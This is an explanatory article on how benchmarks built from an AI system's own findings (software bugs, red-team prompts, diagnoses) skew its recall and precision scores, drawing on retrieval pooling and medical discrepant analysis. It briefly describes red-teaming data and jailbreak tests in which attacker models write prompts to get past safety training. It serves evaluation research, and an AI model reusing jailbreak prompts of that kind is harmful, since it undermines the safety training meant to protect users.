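# Testing AI systems on cases they discovered themselves

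## How a system's findings become test cases

AI systems now find large numbers of software faults, medical diagnoses and weaknesses in other AI models. People who build tests want hard, realistic cases, so they often take them from these findings. If they then use the test to score the system that found the cases, or a closely related one, the score is usually too high, because the test leaves out whatever the system missed. The score can also be too low, for instance when the test consists of cases that an earlier version of the system failed. Both errors come from circularity, which means that the system under test has influenced the cases, the correct answers or the knowledge used to score it.

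### From search to report

A discovery pipeline is an AI system, together with its tools and checking steps, that searches for cases of a given kind. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes one that Anthropic ran in early 2026 to look for security bugs. The team put a program and its source code in an isolated container and asked the model, Claude Mythos Preview, to rate each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting bug. Copies of the model then worked on the program, starting with the highest-rated files and each focusing on a different file. Each copy read the code, guessed what might be wrong, ran the program to check, and returned either a bug report with a working demonstration or a statement that no bug existed. Another copy read the reports and judged whether each bug was "real and interesting",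 to filter out valid but trivial ones. Human specialists checked the most severe bugs before the team told the program's maintainers. A thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings.

Cases drop out at every step, and who or what decides varies by step. For memory errors, a tool named AddressSanitizer determines whether a bug is real, regardless of the model's judgment. When the same team sent the Firefox browser project 112 bugs found by an earlier model, all of them proved genuine. But the model itself chose which files to search first and which bugs were interesting enough to keep. A list of finds can therefore contain no false alarms and still reflect how the model searched, and it may never include a bug in a file the model rated 1.

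### Precision, recall and the list behind them

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with correct answers and a scoring rule. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) also includes in its definition that a research community adopts the set and the rule as a common way to compare methods.

When the task is to find things, a system is judged mainly by its recall and precision. Recall is the share of all real cases that the system finds, and precision is the share of its reported cases that are real. For example, if a program contains 100 real faults and a system reports 50, of which 40 are real, its recall is 40% and its precision is 80%.

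| | Real fault | No fault |
|---|---|---|
| A reports it | True positives: 40 | False positives: 10 |
| A does not report it | False negatives: 60 | True negatives: sound code, which nobody counts |

A's recall is 40 out of 100, or 40%. Its precision is 40 out of 50, or 80%.

In practice, nobody knows the full set of real faults, so benchmark builders use a list of reference answers instead, which changes the definitions of precision and recall. *Antares* (2026), which presents models for locating vulnerabilities in code, defines precision as the fraction of submitted files that appear in the reference list, and recall as the fraction of listed files that the model submitted. If a model reports a real fault that is missing from the list, its precision falls and its recall doesn't improve.

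A reported fault that is missing from the reference list may be a real one that the list does not yet contain, so some evaluators rename precision, the share of a tool's reports that match the list, or leave it out. *A Ground-Truth-Based Evaluation of Vulnerability Detection Across Multiple Ecosystems* (2026), which compares scanning tools with OSV, a public database of vulnerabilities, calls this share "overlap". *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026), a study of AI code review, omits it. Results in *PROBE* (2026) support this caution. The bugs that coding agents found were generally real, yet no agent exceeded 8.1% precision against a list of bugs that maintainers had fixed.

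### Four routes into a test

Builders of security benchmarks often start from confirmed faults. Google's OSS-Fuzz service feeds random inputs to more than 1,000 open-source projects and watches for crashes. When it finds a fault, it keeps the input that caused the crash, alerts the developers and checks whether they have fixed it. In *CyberGym*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) turned 1,507 of these faults into tasks. For each fault, they searched a day's changes to the program for the one that stopped the crash, and kept the versions from just before and just after it. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rewrote the developers' note on that change as a description of the fault, and helped remove cases whose notes were too vague. An agent receives the description and the older version. To pass, it must produce an input that crashes the older version but not the repaired one.

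A conventional tool first found the cases in CyberGym, so the benchmark covers mainly memory errors in C and C++ programs, which are what the crash detectors catch. Some of the AI agents' inputs also crashed the repaired version of a program, which the scoring rule treats as a failure. Wang and colleagues examined these inputs and discovered 17 incomplete repairs and 10 previously unknown faults. Work on *MobileCybench* (2026), a benchmark of 13 Android applications, similarly uncovered 23 unreported vulnerabilities. If someone builds the next benchmark from faults like these, AI agents will have found some of its cases. Anthropic has already done this, reusing faults that Claude Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147 as a benchmark for Mythos Preview.

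A second route begins with red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the resulting prompts become an automated evaluation. Testers of the image generator DALL-E 3 had found ways to obtain misleading, sexually explicit and self-harm imagery. OpenAI used their prompts as seeds from which GPT-4 generated more. A GPT-4 classifier then checked whether the language model that writes DALL-E 3's image requests had refused each bad prompt or rewritten it enough. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), attacker models wrote the prompts for one test of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safety training. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* advises developers to start with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures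 and to turn user reports into test cases.

Published cases can also reach a test through a shared database. Once a software fault is public, it may receive an identifier in CVE, the standard catalogue of known vulnerabilities, or an entry in OSV. A benchmark drawn from the catalogue includes faults from whatever mix of finders contributed to it. In the benchmark that *Antares* uses, 78% of the 500 tasks have CVE identifiers. Another benchmark, SEC-bench, takes its 300 repair tasks from OSS-Fuzz and CVE. *PatchBench* (2026) raises the concern that agents may reproduce published repairs from memory.

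The last route is the least visible, because it changes a benchmark that already exists. *CodeReviewBench* (2026) tests AI tools that comment on proposed changes to code, partly against a list of 136 issues in 50 such changes. Greptile, a company that sells an AI code reviewer, created the benchmark, Utture refined it, and *CodeReviewBench* removed one wrong entry and added severity ratings. A comparison with the comments of 20 tools then exposed gaps. The list omitted a flaw, flagged by five tools, that lets an attacker run scripts in a web page. Six issues on the list were not flagged by any tool.

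Issues that several tools report are the obvious ones to add to a benchmark, but tools with similar training may raise the same false alarms, so *CodeReviewBench* calls for closer human examination. Even when an added issue is real, adding it raises the recall of the tools that reported it, while a tool that alone found another real issue still gets no credit for it.

A case is held-out if nobody used it to build, train, tune or select the system under test. None of the four routes ensures this, so builders have to arrange it separately. *CWE-bench* (2026) plants vulnerabilities in real programs instead of relying on finders. It makes 100 of its 250 tasks public and withholds the other 150 so that no published fix exists for them. A case can also be held-out for one system but not for another. For example, a prompt that is new to one model may have been developed by attacking a different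 one.

### What the score is for

Whether circularity matters depends on how the test is used. In the example above, the 40 real faults that system A found could become the whole benchmark.

One use is a regression test, which checks only whether a known fault has come back. The developers repair the 40 faults and rerun the 40 demonstrations before each release. It doesn't matter who found the faults or that A missed 60 others, because nobody is using the test to draw conclusions about other faults. Anthropic's guide sets the expected pass rate for such tests at nearly 100%, and OpenAI used regression testing to check GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds. A developer who trains a model on the exact prompts in the set may teach it to refuse those and little else, but a pass would still show that those prompts no longer work.

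The same 40 faults are a poor basis for ranking systems. Suppose system B is exactly as good as A. It also files 50 reports, of which 40 are real, but only 20 of its real faults are among A's. If A repeats its earlier work, it scores 100% recall and 80% precision. B scores 50% recall, and its precision is only 40% because its other 20 real faults count as false alarms. Wohnig and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which two models each solve half of all tasks but the test contains only tasks that the first solves and the second fails.

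The way test cases are selected can also put a system at a disadvantage. According to Wohnig and colleagues, Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, kept only questions that five chosen models all failed, which biases the results against those five and in favour of any other model. OpenAI's jailbreak test has the same kind of bias. Its attacker models were instructed to break past GPT models, so OpenAI describes the lower refusal rates of GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol as expected. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that had produced none of Astra's training data, which makes them a good check on whether Astra merely learned its training attacks. They don't remove the bias against the older models, however, so the gap between those models and Astra reflects both real progress and the way the prompts were produced.

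The third use is estimating how much a system finds or how often it fails, and this is where the error can be largest. In the example, A's true recall is 40%, but the benchmark puts it at 100%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports failure rates on both selected and representative conversations. One test set consists of difficult conversations built around cases that existing models had handled badly, and on its harassment portion GPT-5.5 gave an unacceptable answer about 18% of the time. OpenAI also had the model answer a broadly representative sample of recent conversations, and estimated that 0.056% of turns might violate the harassment policy. The first figure is about 300 times the second. OpenAI describes the second method as experimental and sometimes biased, but the bias would have to be enormous to close that gap. The two figures measure different things, and only the second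 indicates how often users will encounter the problem.

### An old mistake

Other fields had this problem long before AI did. It arose when researchers judged search engines against documents that the engines themselves had retrieved (pooling), and when evaluators of medical tests rechecked only the samples on which two tests disagreed (discrepant analysis). An early general statement comes from neuroscience, where Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues used the term "double dipping" for using one data set both to select what to analyse and to analyse it. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), they used all of the data to pick out the points in brain scans that responded differently to different conditions, and only then split the data into a training half and a test half. A simple classifier could apparently tell from the test half which task a person was doing, with over 90%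 accuracy. The same procedure gave equivalent results on random numbers, where a sound analysis would have given about 50%. Splitting the data had not helped, because both halves had already been used to select the points. For the same reason, it doesn't help a developer to divide a pipeline's finds into a training set and a test set after the pipeline has chosen them all. Of 134 brain-imaging papers from 2008 that Kriegeskorte and colleagues checked, 57 contained at least one such analysis, although they did not conclude that the main claims of all 57 were wrong.

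### Where the influence enters

A system can affect its own score at five points between the first search and the final test:

1. Cases that neither the system nor any other finder discovered are missing from the list, so nobody counts them as misses.
2. The system, or one much like it, helps to decide which answers are correct, and its mistakes then pass as the truth.
3. Its way of searching and filtering sets the mix of cases, which may be easier, harder or simply different from those that occur in use.
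4. Its finds, once public, enter training data or the databases that it consults during the test.
5. Developers repeat the cycle of discovery, selection and testing, and each round adapts the system to the cases, or the cases to the system, a little more.

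## Recall when the list of known cases includes the system's own finds

Suppose a program contains 1,000 faults. An AI system searches it and finds 300, so its true recall is 30%. People search the same program independently and find 200 faults, 60 of which the system also found. Together they find 440 different faults, leaving 560 unknown.

An evaluator who scores the system against the people's list alone gets the correct recall of 30%, since the system found 60 of the 200 listed faults. The 800 faults missing from the list don't bias this estimate as long as they are as hard for the system to find as the listed ones. If the evaluator then adds the system's own confirmed finds to make the list more complete, the list more than doubles to 440 faults. The system found 300 of these, so its measured recall rises to 68%, which is a much worse estimate.

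This happens because the merged list contains every fault the system found but only some of those it missed. The system missed 700 faults, and the list includes only the 140 of those that people found, so the recall calculation leaves out the other 560.

An equally good rival does not get this advantage. If it also finds 300 of the 1,000 faults but works independently, about 132 of its finds will be among the 440 on the merged list, and it scores 30%. Even a rival that finds 600 faults would score only 60% and rank below the first system. A rival that searches in a similar way to the first system, and shares 240 of its 300 finds with it, scores about 57%, although it is no better at finding faults than the independent rival with 300 finds.

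Equally good systems find different things in practice. *CodeReviewBench* tested one simple code-review agent with three combinations of OpenAI and Anthropic models. Each version found 48 of the listed issues, but the number found per code change differed between versions in 34 of the 50 changes, so they were not the same 48 issues. If one version's finds had become the list, the other two would have looked worse despite finding just as many of the original issues.

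### How large the error gets

Let r be the system's recall and h the recall of all the other finders combined. If they search independently, they have a share rh of all real faults in common, so the merged list covers a share r + h − rh. All of the system's finds are on it, which gives:

measured recall = r / (r + h − rh)

In the example, this is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2 − 0.06), or 0.68. The formula divides the true recall by the list's completeness, which is the share of all real faults it contains. Here that share is 44%, so the system's recall looks 2.3 times as high as it is.

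| Recall of the other finders (h) | System that finds 10% | System that finds 30% | System that finds 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| 50% | 18% | 46% | 75% |
| 20% | 36% | 68% | 88% |
| 5% | 69% | 90% | 97% |
| 1% | 92% | 98% | 99% |

As h shrinks, the score approaches 100% for any system, and the test stops separating poor systems from good ones. A small h is likely when an AI system searches code that few people have examined.

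When h is zero, the system's finds are the whole list. In *A Ground-Truth-Based Evaluation of Vulnerability Detection Across Multiple Ecosystems*, for example, all 1,000 reference entries come from the OSV database. OSV would score perfectly "by construction", so the researchers leave it out of the ranking and compare five other tools. Resemblance to OSV may still affect the results. Trivy, a scanner that draws partly on OSV's data, had the highest recall, at 96%, and OSS Index, which has its own curated database, had the lowest, at 61%. A comparison with OSV alone can't show whether OSS Index misses more vulnerabilities or holds a different selection of them.

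The formula assumes that the finders work independently, which is often untrue. People and AI systems may both find the easy faults first. If 120 of the people's 200 faults were also among the system's finds, the system would score 60% on the people's list and 79% on the merged one. If people searched mainly where the system did not and only 20 faults overlapped, the scores would be 10% and 63%. A list made by others can therefore also give a wrong score, either too high or too low, whereas the merged list always gives one that is too high here. Even with no overlap, the system would score 60% on the merged list. Capture-recapture, a method for estimating how many faults nobody has found, also starts from the overlap between finders and has the same problem with dependence.

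### Real finds that count as false alarms

An incomplete list affects precision differently, because real finds missing from the list count as false reports. If the system in the example filed 375 reports, of which 300 were real, its true precision is 80%. But only 60 of its reports match the people's list, so an evaluator who relied on that list would put its precision at 16%. Adding the system's confirmed finds to the list fully corrects the system's figure but helps the independent rival much less, because most of the rival's real finds are still missing.

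| Reference list | Faults listed | System's recall | Rival's recall | System's precision | Rival's precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All real faults | 1,000 | 30% | 30% | 80% | 80% |
| People's finds | 200 | 30% | 30% | 16% | 16% |
| People's and system's finds | 440 | 68% | 30% | 80% | 35% |
| People's, system's and rival's finds | 608 | 49% | 49% | 80% | 80% |

An evaluator who sees a precision of 16% has good reason to add the system's confirmed finds, since they are real faults and the score is unfair without them. But adding them also inflates the system's recall. In the last row, the evaluator also checks the rival's reports. Both systems then have the correct precision and equal recall, so the comparison is fair. Their recall is still far too high, because the list omits the 392 faults that nobody has found.

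In the comparison with OSV, the GitHub Advisory Database matched 948 of the 1,000 entries but also returned 931 vulnerabilities that OSV did not list for the same software. An evaluator cannot tell how selective GitHub's database is without checking those 931 one by one.

### Pooling

Researchers who test search engines have dealt with incomplete lists for decades. In their earliest test collections, people judged every document for every question, which is impossible with a million documents. Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues (2007), in *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections*, describe the usual solution, pooling, which they trace to work by Karen Sparck Jones and Keith van Rijsbergen in 1975. TREC, a series of annual workshops that began in 1992, made it standard practice. It works as follows:

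1. The organisers choose a set of documents and a set of topics, each of which describes what a searcher wants to know.
2. Each participating system ranks the documents for each topic. One such set of rankings is a run.
3. The organisers take the top documents from each run, often the first 100, and merge them. The result is the pool.
4. People judge every document in the pool as relevant or not.
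5. The organisers treat all documents outside the pool as irrelevant and score every run against the resulting list.

The merged list of 440 faults is a kind of pool, but only people and one AI system contributed to it. Ordinarily, every system being compared contributes to the pool, and to the same depth.

In *Building Reusable Test Collections*, Voorhees distinguishes between fair and reusable collections. A collection is fair if it has no bias against the systems that helped to build it, and reusable if it is also fair to systems that did not. Organisers can make a collection fair by letting everyone contribute. Making it reusable is harder, because that depends on whether the contributors together found a good sample of the relevant documents.

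In 1998, Justin Zobel tested this on three TREC collections. According to Buckley and colleagues, he scored each run twice, first with the full list and then without the relevant documents that only that run had contributed. The difference indicates how much lower a system would score if it were tested after the pool had closed. Scores fell by an average of 0.5% in one collection and 2.2% in another. Later tests were stricter and removed everything that only one team had found, but the drops were similar in two other collections, at 0.8% and 1.1%. Scores can change by about as much when different people judge the documents, so researchers considered these collections reusable. In two collections for searching across languages, the average drops were 6.3% and 8.0%, so reusing those calls for more caution.

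Zobel also found that the pools had missed many relevant documents, so measured recall was generally too high. TREC's summary of his study adds that the missing documents were spread roughly evenly across systems but very unevenly across topics. The roughly even spread across systems explains how the collections could overstate recall and still rank systems properly.

#### When fifty runs were not enough

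Pooling failed more seriously in a collection of about a million news articles that TREC built in 2005. The organisers expected a good pool because fifty runs contributed their top 55 documents for each of 50 topics, and the methods were unusually varied, with people helping to search in some runs. One run, from Chris Buckley's company Sabir Research, built its queries from words common in documents that people had judged relevant to the same topics in an earlier collection. Of the 2,750 documents it added to the pool, about 405 were relevant documents that no other run had contributed. That was a higher share than for any earlier run in TREC's main collections.

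With those documents on the list, the Sabir run had a mean average precision of 0.266. This measure runs from 0 to 1. It rewards a system for ranking relevant documents near the top and gives no credit for relevant documents it misses. Without those documents on the list, the score would have been 0.202, a drop of 23%. The next largest drop was 12%, and all other runs lost 8% or less.

Buckley and colleagues traced the problem to the way the other systems ranked documents. Those systems put documents containing the words of the topic's title first, which is sensible, but a large collection has so many of these documents that they filled the pool and left little room for relevant documents with different wording. Having fifty contributors did little to prevent this, because most of them favored the same kind of document.

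Zobel's test can reveal a gap of this kind only if at least one contributor differs from the others. Buckley and colleagues warn that if all the runs come from similar systems, few documents will be unique to any of them and the test will show no bias. Without the Sabir run, the test would have shown much less sign of a problem in the 2005 collection. Similarly, when a list of software faults comes from several AI tools that use related models, close agreement between the tools may mean that the list is nearly complete, or only that the tools miss the same faults.

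More recent systems have the same problem. Webis' *Bootstrapped nDCG Estimation in the Presence of Unjudged Documents* (2023) gives the example of ANCE, which uses a neural network to match questions with documents. When researchers tested it on TREC-COVID, a collection of coronavirus research, nobody had judged 22.4% of the documents in its top ten. Once people judged them, its score rose from 0.652 to 0.735. Even so, when Voorhees rescored the 143 submissions from TREC-COVID's first round after a second round of judging had lengthened the list, their order changed little overall, although one submission moved 33 places on one measure.

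#### Why more finds can make a list worse

Voorhees argues that a benchmark builder should not always collect as many real cases as possible. The example comes from an experiment with a method that saves effort by favouring whichever runs have supplied the most relevant documents so far. One topic had 324 relevant documents, more than the budget of about 300 judgments could cover. One run had 98 relevant documents in its top 100, so the method kept selecting documents from it. That run supplied a third of the relevant documents on the final list, to the exclusion of others. The method was good at finding relevant documents, but the resulting list was unfair even to runs that had taken part.

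Voorhees concludes that the aim should be an unbiased set of relevant documents, not the largest one, and adds that nobody knows how to guarantee an unbiased set. A builder who fills a benchmark from the most productive discovery pipeline makes the mistake of putting size ahead of lack of bias. Even if all the pipeline's finds are real, each one biases the list in the pipeline's favour.

### Leaving out one family at a time

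In *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection*, Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues at JPMorganChase (2026) measured how much an incomplete pool can distort a comparison of current systems. They tested 11 systems that retrieve documents for a language model to use in its answers. Five use embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings are close together. One, BM25, matches keywords, and the other five combine keywords with embeddings. The systems belong to six families, one for each of the five embedding models and one for BM25.

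Each system returned its top 100 documents for every query in four datasets. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then graded every document in the pool as not relevant, partly relevant or fully relevant. (Using a language model as the judge has risks of its own, and Otero and Parapar (2026), in *Hybrid Pooling with LLMs via Relevance Context Learning*, have people judge the top three documents from each system and leave only the rest to a model.)

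For each family, Nelson and colleagues treated the documents that only that family had retrieved as irrelevant. This simulates testing a new system when nobody has checked the documents that only it finds. They counted how many pairs of systems switched order in the ranking and recorded the largest drop in nDCG@10, which scores the quality and order of the first ten results from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Subject | Queries | Pairs that changed places | Largest loss in nDCG@10 |
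|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-COVID | Coronavirus research | 50 | 10 | 0.055 |
| FiQA | Financial questions | 648 | 8 | 0.033 |
| FinRAGBench-V | Financial documents with tables and figures | 536 | 1 | 0.012 |
| Natural Questions | General questions | 500 | 0 | 0.008 |

How much a family loses therefore depends heavily on the dataset. Nelson and colleagues attribute the small effect on Natural Questions to the greater overlap between the families' results. If other systems retrieve the same documents, leaving one family out removes little. Losses of a few hundredths can decide a choice between products. When the bank ranked systems for its own news service, the top five were within 0.01 of one another, though on a different measure.

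The remedy is to judge the additional documents whenever a new system is added, add the relevant ones to the list, and rescore every system. This removed all 19 ranking errors, as it had to, because the errors were differences from the ranking on the full pool, and judging the missing documents restores that pool. The useful findings are the size of the errors and the modest cost of avoiding them. Judging each system's results separately would have taken 1.9 million judgments, and pooling them reduced this to about 650,000. In its own work, the bank began with 5 system configurations and reached 62 after four weeks, for about $800 in total.

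Recall scores change as the list grows. For a single query, the order of the systems already tested can't change, because the number of relevant documents on the list is the same for all of them. If that number doubles, the recall of each of these systems halves. Their order can change only in the average over many queries, since some lists grow more than others. Nelson and colleagues checked for this by adding the 11 systems in 500 random orders. No pair changed places on two of the datasets, and the pairs that did on the other two had final scores that differed by less than 0.001.

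The absolute scores are much less trustworthy. Nelson and colleagues also scored the systems against each dataset's published list of human judgments. On TREC-COVID, where the human list was much longer, recall was on average 161% higher when they used the pool instead. On FiQA, where people had marked fewer than three relevant documents per question, it was 39% lower, because GPT-4.1 accepted many more. Yet the rankings by recall were similar with either list, with correlations of 0.82 and 0.86. A team can use such a pool to help choose between systems, but not to measure how much any of them misses.

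The remedy will also cost more in other fields. GPT-4.1 graded a document for about a tenth of a cent, but to confirm a software fault, someone may have to reproduce it, check whether it is a duplicate and ask the program's maintainers. Benchmark builders who can't afford this for every new system could at least report the share of each system's findings that nobody has checked, such as the 22.4% for ANCE.

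### When several tools report the same missing bug

Unchecked findings can also point to gaps in a list. *CodeReviewBench* used them to check its list of 136 issues in 50 code changes. It took the 20 tools' comments that matched nothing on the list, grouped those with similar wording, and kept the groups in which at least three independent families of tools had raised the same concern. This left 41 groups, equal to about 30% of the number of issues on the list.

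The researchers read the largest groups and found that many described real bugs. Ten tools reported an off-by-one error in code that orders items on a web page. Six reported that a program used a value without first checking that it existed, which could make the program crash. Other groups described valid but minor problems that the people who made the list may have left out on purpose, so the 41 groups are only possible omissions.

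Reviewing the changes again doesn't seem to solve the problem. Different people have curated the same 50 changes several times, and each time they found real issues that the previous round had missed, with no sign that the issues were running out. This matters more because companies that sell these tools also make the lists. *CodeReviewBench* cites an analysis by DeepSource, a maker of such tools, according to which every vendor that publishes a benchmark comes first on it. Two of the *CodeReviewBench* researchers work for Greptile and Augment, whose tools it evaluates and whose earlier data it builds on. They disclose this and say they audited the data before using it.

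The researchers conclude that the incomplete list makes precision look too low and recall too high. The claim about precision is well supported. Half of the commercial tools had a precision below 44.5% on the list, whereas experts who examined 150 comments on other code changes judged that 61% of them identified real issues. This comparison is rough because the samples differ, but like the evidence from the 41 groups, it suggests that the list understates precision.

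The claim about recall needs a further assumption, because a short list gives too high a figure only if a tool finds a smaller share of the missing issues than of the listed ones. If the shares are equal, the figure is correct, as in the 1,000-fault example. A smaller share is plausible for issues that no tool or person has noticed, but not obvious for the 41 groups, which several tools did notice. Suppose all 41 are real and two tools each found 68 of the original 136 issues, or 50%. If one tool also reported 30 of the 41 and the other reported none, the first tool's recall would rise to 55% on the longer list and the second's would fall to 38%, a large difference that the existing list does not show.

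Requiring agreement between tools also excludes bugs that only one tool found. As with the news articles in 2005, such a rule adds more of the kinds of cases that most systems already look for.

### Faults that earlier tools found or removed

Earlier tools may have shaped a list of known cases even when the system under test contributed nothing to it. Researchers who work on fuzzers, which feed random inputs to software to make it crash, have described two such effects that work in opposite directions.

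Many tests of fuzzers use harvested bugs, which are real faults that someone has already found and reported. Gopinath, Görz and Groce (2022), in *Mutation Analysis*, point out that a part of a program with many known bugs may not have more bugs than other parts, because its bugs may only have been easier to detect. A tool that does well on harvested bugs is therefore good at finding the kinds of bugs people already know how to find, and the test may penalise a tool that is best at finding new kinds. Görz, Mathis and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis*, raise a related doubt about artificial bugs modelled on past repairs. They don't see how anyone could have predicted Heartbleed or log4shell, two of the best-known security flaws of recent years, from earlier faults.

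This first effect favours tools that resemble past finders. It would apply to *CyberGym*, for example, whose faults all came from Google's fuzzing service.

The second effect is a form of survivorship bias. Developers commonly run AFL, a popular fuzzer, before they release a program, and fix the faults it finds. Those faults never appear in the released version, so nobody can collect them later, and AFL gets a low score on the bugs that remain. Gopinath and colleagues note that using the remaining bugs favors tools that find what AFL can't, even if these tools are worse at finding what AFL finds easily.

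In the 1,000-fault example, suppose developers use one tool before release and repair the 300 faults it finds. People later build a benchmark from the 700 that remain. If the tool found everything it could the first time, it now scores 0%, while an equally good and independent rival scores 30%. The developers might wrongly conclude that they should switch. But if their next program also has 1,000 faults, either tool will find 300 of them. Görz and colleagues warn that replacing AFL with a tool that does well on harvested faults may not bring the expected improvement, because the new tool may miss the faults that AFL used to remove.

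Both effects can apply to an AI system that searches for bugs. Its measured recall will be too high if the benchmark consists of the system's own reports and the old program versions that still contain those faults. If developers ran the system first and the benchmark contains only what others found in the repaired programs, measured recall will be too low. A public catalogue can mix faults of both kinds, which makes the direction of the error hard to predict unless the catalogue records who found each fault and which tools the developers had already used. Partly for this reason, both groups of researchers prefer mutation analysis, which makes small artificial changes throughout a program so that the choice of faults doesn't depend on what earlier tools found.

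## Correct answers decided with the system's help

When a system and a reference list disagree, either could be wrong. If evaluators recheck only the disputed cases and correct the list accordingly, the system's score can rise but never fall. Medical researchers argued over this problem in the 1990s, when laboratories were introducing tests that detect a microbe's genetic material. Those tests could pick up infections that the older method, growing the microbe in a culture, had missed. An evaluator who trusted the culture would have counted each of these detections as a false alarm.

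### Retesting only the disagreements

Many researchers dealt with this by discrepant analysis, also called discrepant resolution:

1. They ran the new test and the reference test on every sample.
2. Where the two disagreed, they ran a third test, the resolver.
3. Where the resolver's result matched the new test's, they changed the reference answer.
4. They recalculated the new test's scores from the revised answers.

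In medicine, recall goes by the name of sensitivity: the share of people with a condition whom the test identifies. Its counterpart, specificity, is the share of people without the condition whom the test correctly clears. Before any retesting, the counts look like this:

| | Reference positive | Reference negative |
|---|---|---|
| New test positive | a (true positives) | b (false positives) |
| New test negative | c (false negatives) | d (true negatives) |

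Sensitivity is a / (a + c) and specificity is d / (b + d). Suppose the resolver confirms x of the b samples that only the new test found positive. Those samples move from b to a, which gives:

sensitivity = (a + x) / (a + x + c)

specificity = d / (b − x + d)

Sensitivity goes up because adding the same number to the top and bottom of a fraction below 1 brings it closer to 1. Specificity goes up because its denominator shrinks. Retesting the c samples also raises both, since any that change move to d. No sample can leave a or d, because nobody retests the samples on which the two tests agreed.

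The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), issued by the US Food and Drug Administration, contains an example with 220 people in which the truth is known:

| New test | Reference | People | Have the condition | Do not have it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 | 1 |
| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 | 3 |
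| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 | 165 |

The two tests agree on 211 people, or 95.9%. A perfect resolver then supports the new test in eight of the nine disputed cases. Once the evaluator has changed those eight reference answers, apparent agreement is 219 out of 220, or 99.5%. The effect on the two scores is less flattering to the method:

| | Before retesting | After retesting | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
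| Sensitivity | 90.9% | 97.8% | 86.3% |
| Specificity | 97.2% | 100% | 99.4% |

All eight corrections were right, but the sensitivity estimate got worse, from 4.6 percentage points too high before the retesting to 11.5 points too high afterwards. The cause is the six people in the bottom row who have the condition and whom both tests missed. The specificity estimate improved from 2.2 points too low to 0.6 points too high.

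Apparent agreement can rise even if the resolver doesn't work. The FDA points out that a coin flip would improve it. With nine disputed cases, a coin would match the new test in four or five, and agreement would rise to about 98%. A broken machine that always gives a positive result would move all five samples in the second row, as the perfect resolver did. A resolver that repeated the new test's answers would bring agreement to 100%. A higher score after such retesting is therefore not evidence that the new test is accurate.

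The FDA's nonbinding guidance calls discrepant resolution "a more complicated wrong solution" and advises companies to publish the original table rather than use the revised answers to calculate any measure of performance. If the reference is known to be imperfect, they should describe the results as "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement", so that readers don't mistake them for sensitivity and specificity. To estimate sensitivity and specificity, they need a resolver that is the best available method for establishing the condition, and they must use it on at least some of the cases where the two tests agreed. According to the FDA, repeating the new test on the disputed samples provides no useful information about its performance.

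Researchers can still investigate disagreements, which may explain why a test fails, but they differ in how they report the results. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* gives the results of retesting disputed samples but leaves the performance figures unchanged. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* covers 62 disputed results, 34 of which remained unresolved, and reports that positive agreement "improved" to 95.3% after retesting.

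### When the correction helps

A reasonable defence of discrepant analysis is that leaving the reference uncorrected can be worse. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, note that errors in the reference usually lower a new test's scores. In a hypothetical case they cite, a test with a true sensitivity of 98% appears to have a sensitivity of 67.1%. Discrepant analysis raises scores, so the two errors may partly cancel. Hawkins and colleagues find no general rule about whether the estimate with or without discrepant analysis will be closer to the truth.

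*Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates*, a 1998 paper in the *Journal of Clinical Microbiology*, examined the bias from discrepant analysis in genetic tests for chlamydia, with cell culture as the reference. It concluded that discrepant analysis biased specificity estimates only slightly, and generally less than relying on culture alone. The accuracy of the sensitivity estimate, however, depended critically on whether culture gave even rare false positives.

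An invented example shows why such rare errors matter. Suppose 50 of 1,000 people are infected and culture finds 40 of them. The new test finds 45, including 36 of the 40, and gives no false positives, so its true sensitivity is 90%. Evaluators retest only the samples that are positive on the new test and negative on culture.

| | Sensitivity judged by culture alone | Sensitivity after discrepant analysis |
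|---|---|---|
| Culture gives no false positives | 90% | 92% |
| Culture wrongly finds 10 of the 950 healthy people infected | 72% | 76% |

In the first row, the correction makes a good sensitivity estimate slightly worse. In the second, ten of the 950 healthy people are wrongly counted as infected, so the new test appears to have missed ten infections, which lowers its estimated sensitivity by 18 points. Discrepant analysis recovers only four of those points, since nobody retests the ten people. In both rows it brings the specificity estimate from about 99% to the correct 100%. A few mistakes change specificity very little because most people tested are healthy, but they can change sensitivity a lot because few people are infected.

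An evaluator who wanted to rely on this defence would need to know how often culture gives false positives, which they can learn by retesting a random sample of the agreements but not by retesting the disagreements in this way. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate the method with 3,000 invented specimens, retesting 200 from each of the four groups with a perfect resolver. The last column scales the results up to the whole group.

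| New test | Reference | Specimens | Positive among the 200 retested | Estimated positives in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 1,800 | 190 | 1,710 |
| Positive | Negative | 600 | 80 | 240 |
| Negative | Positive | 200 | 30 | 30 |
| Negative | Negative | 400 | 30 | 60 |

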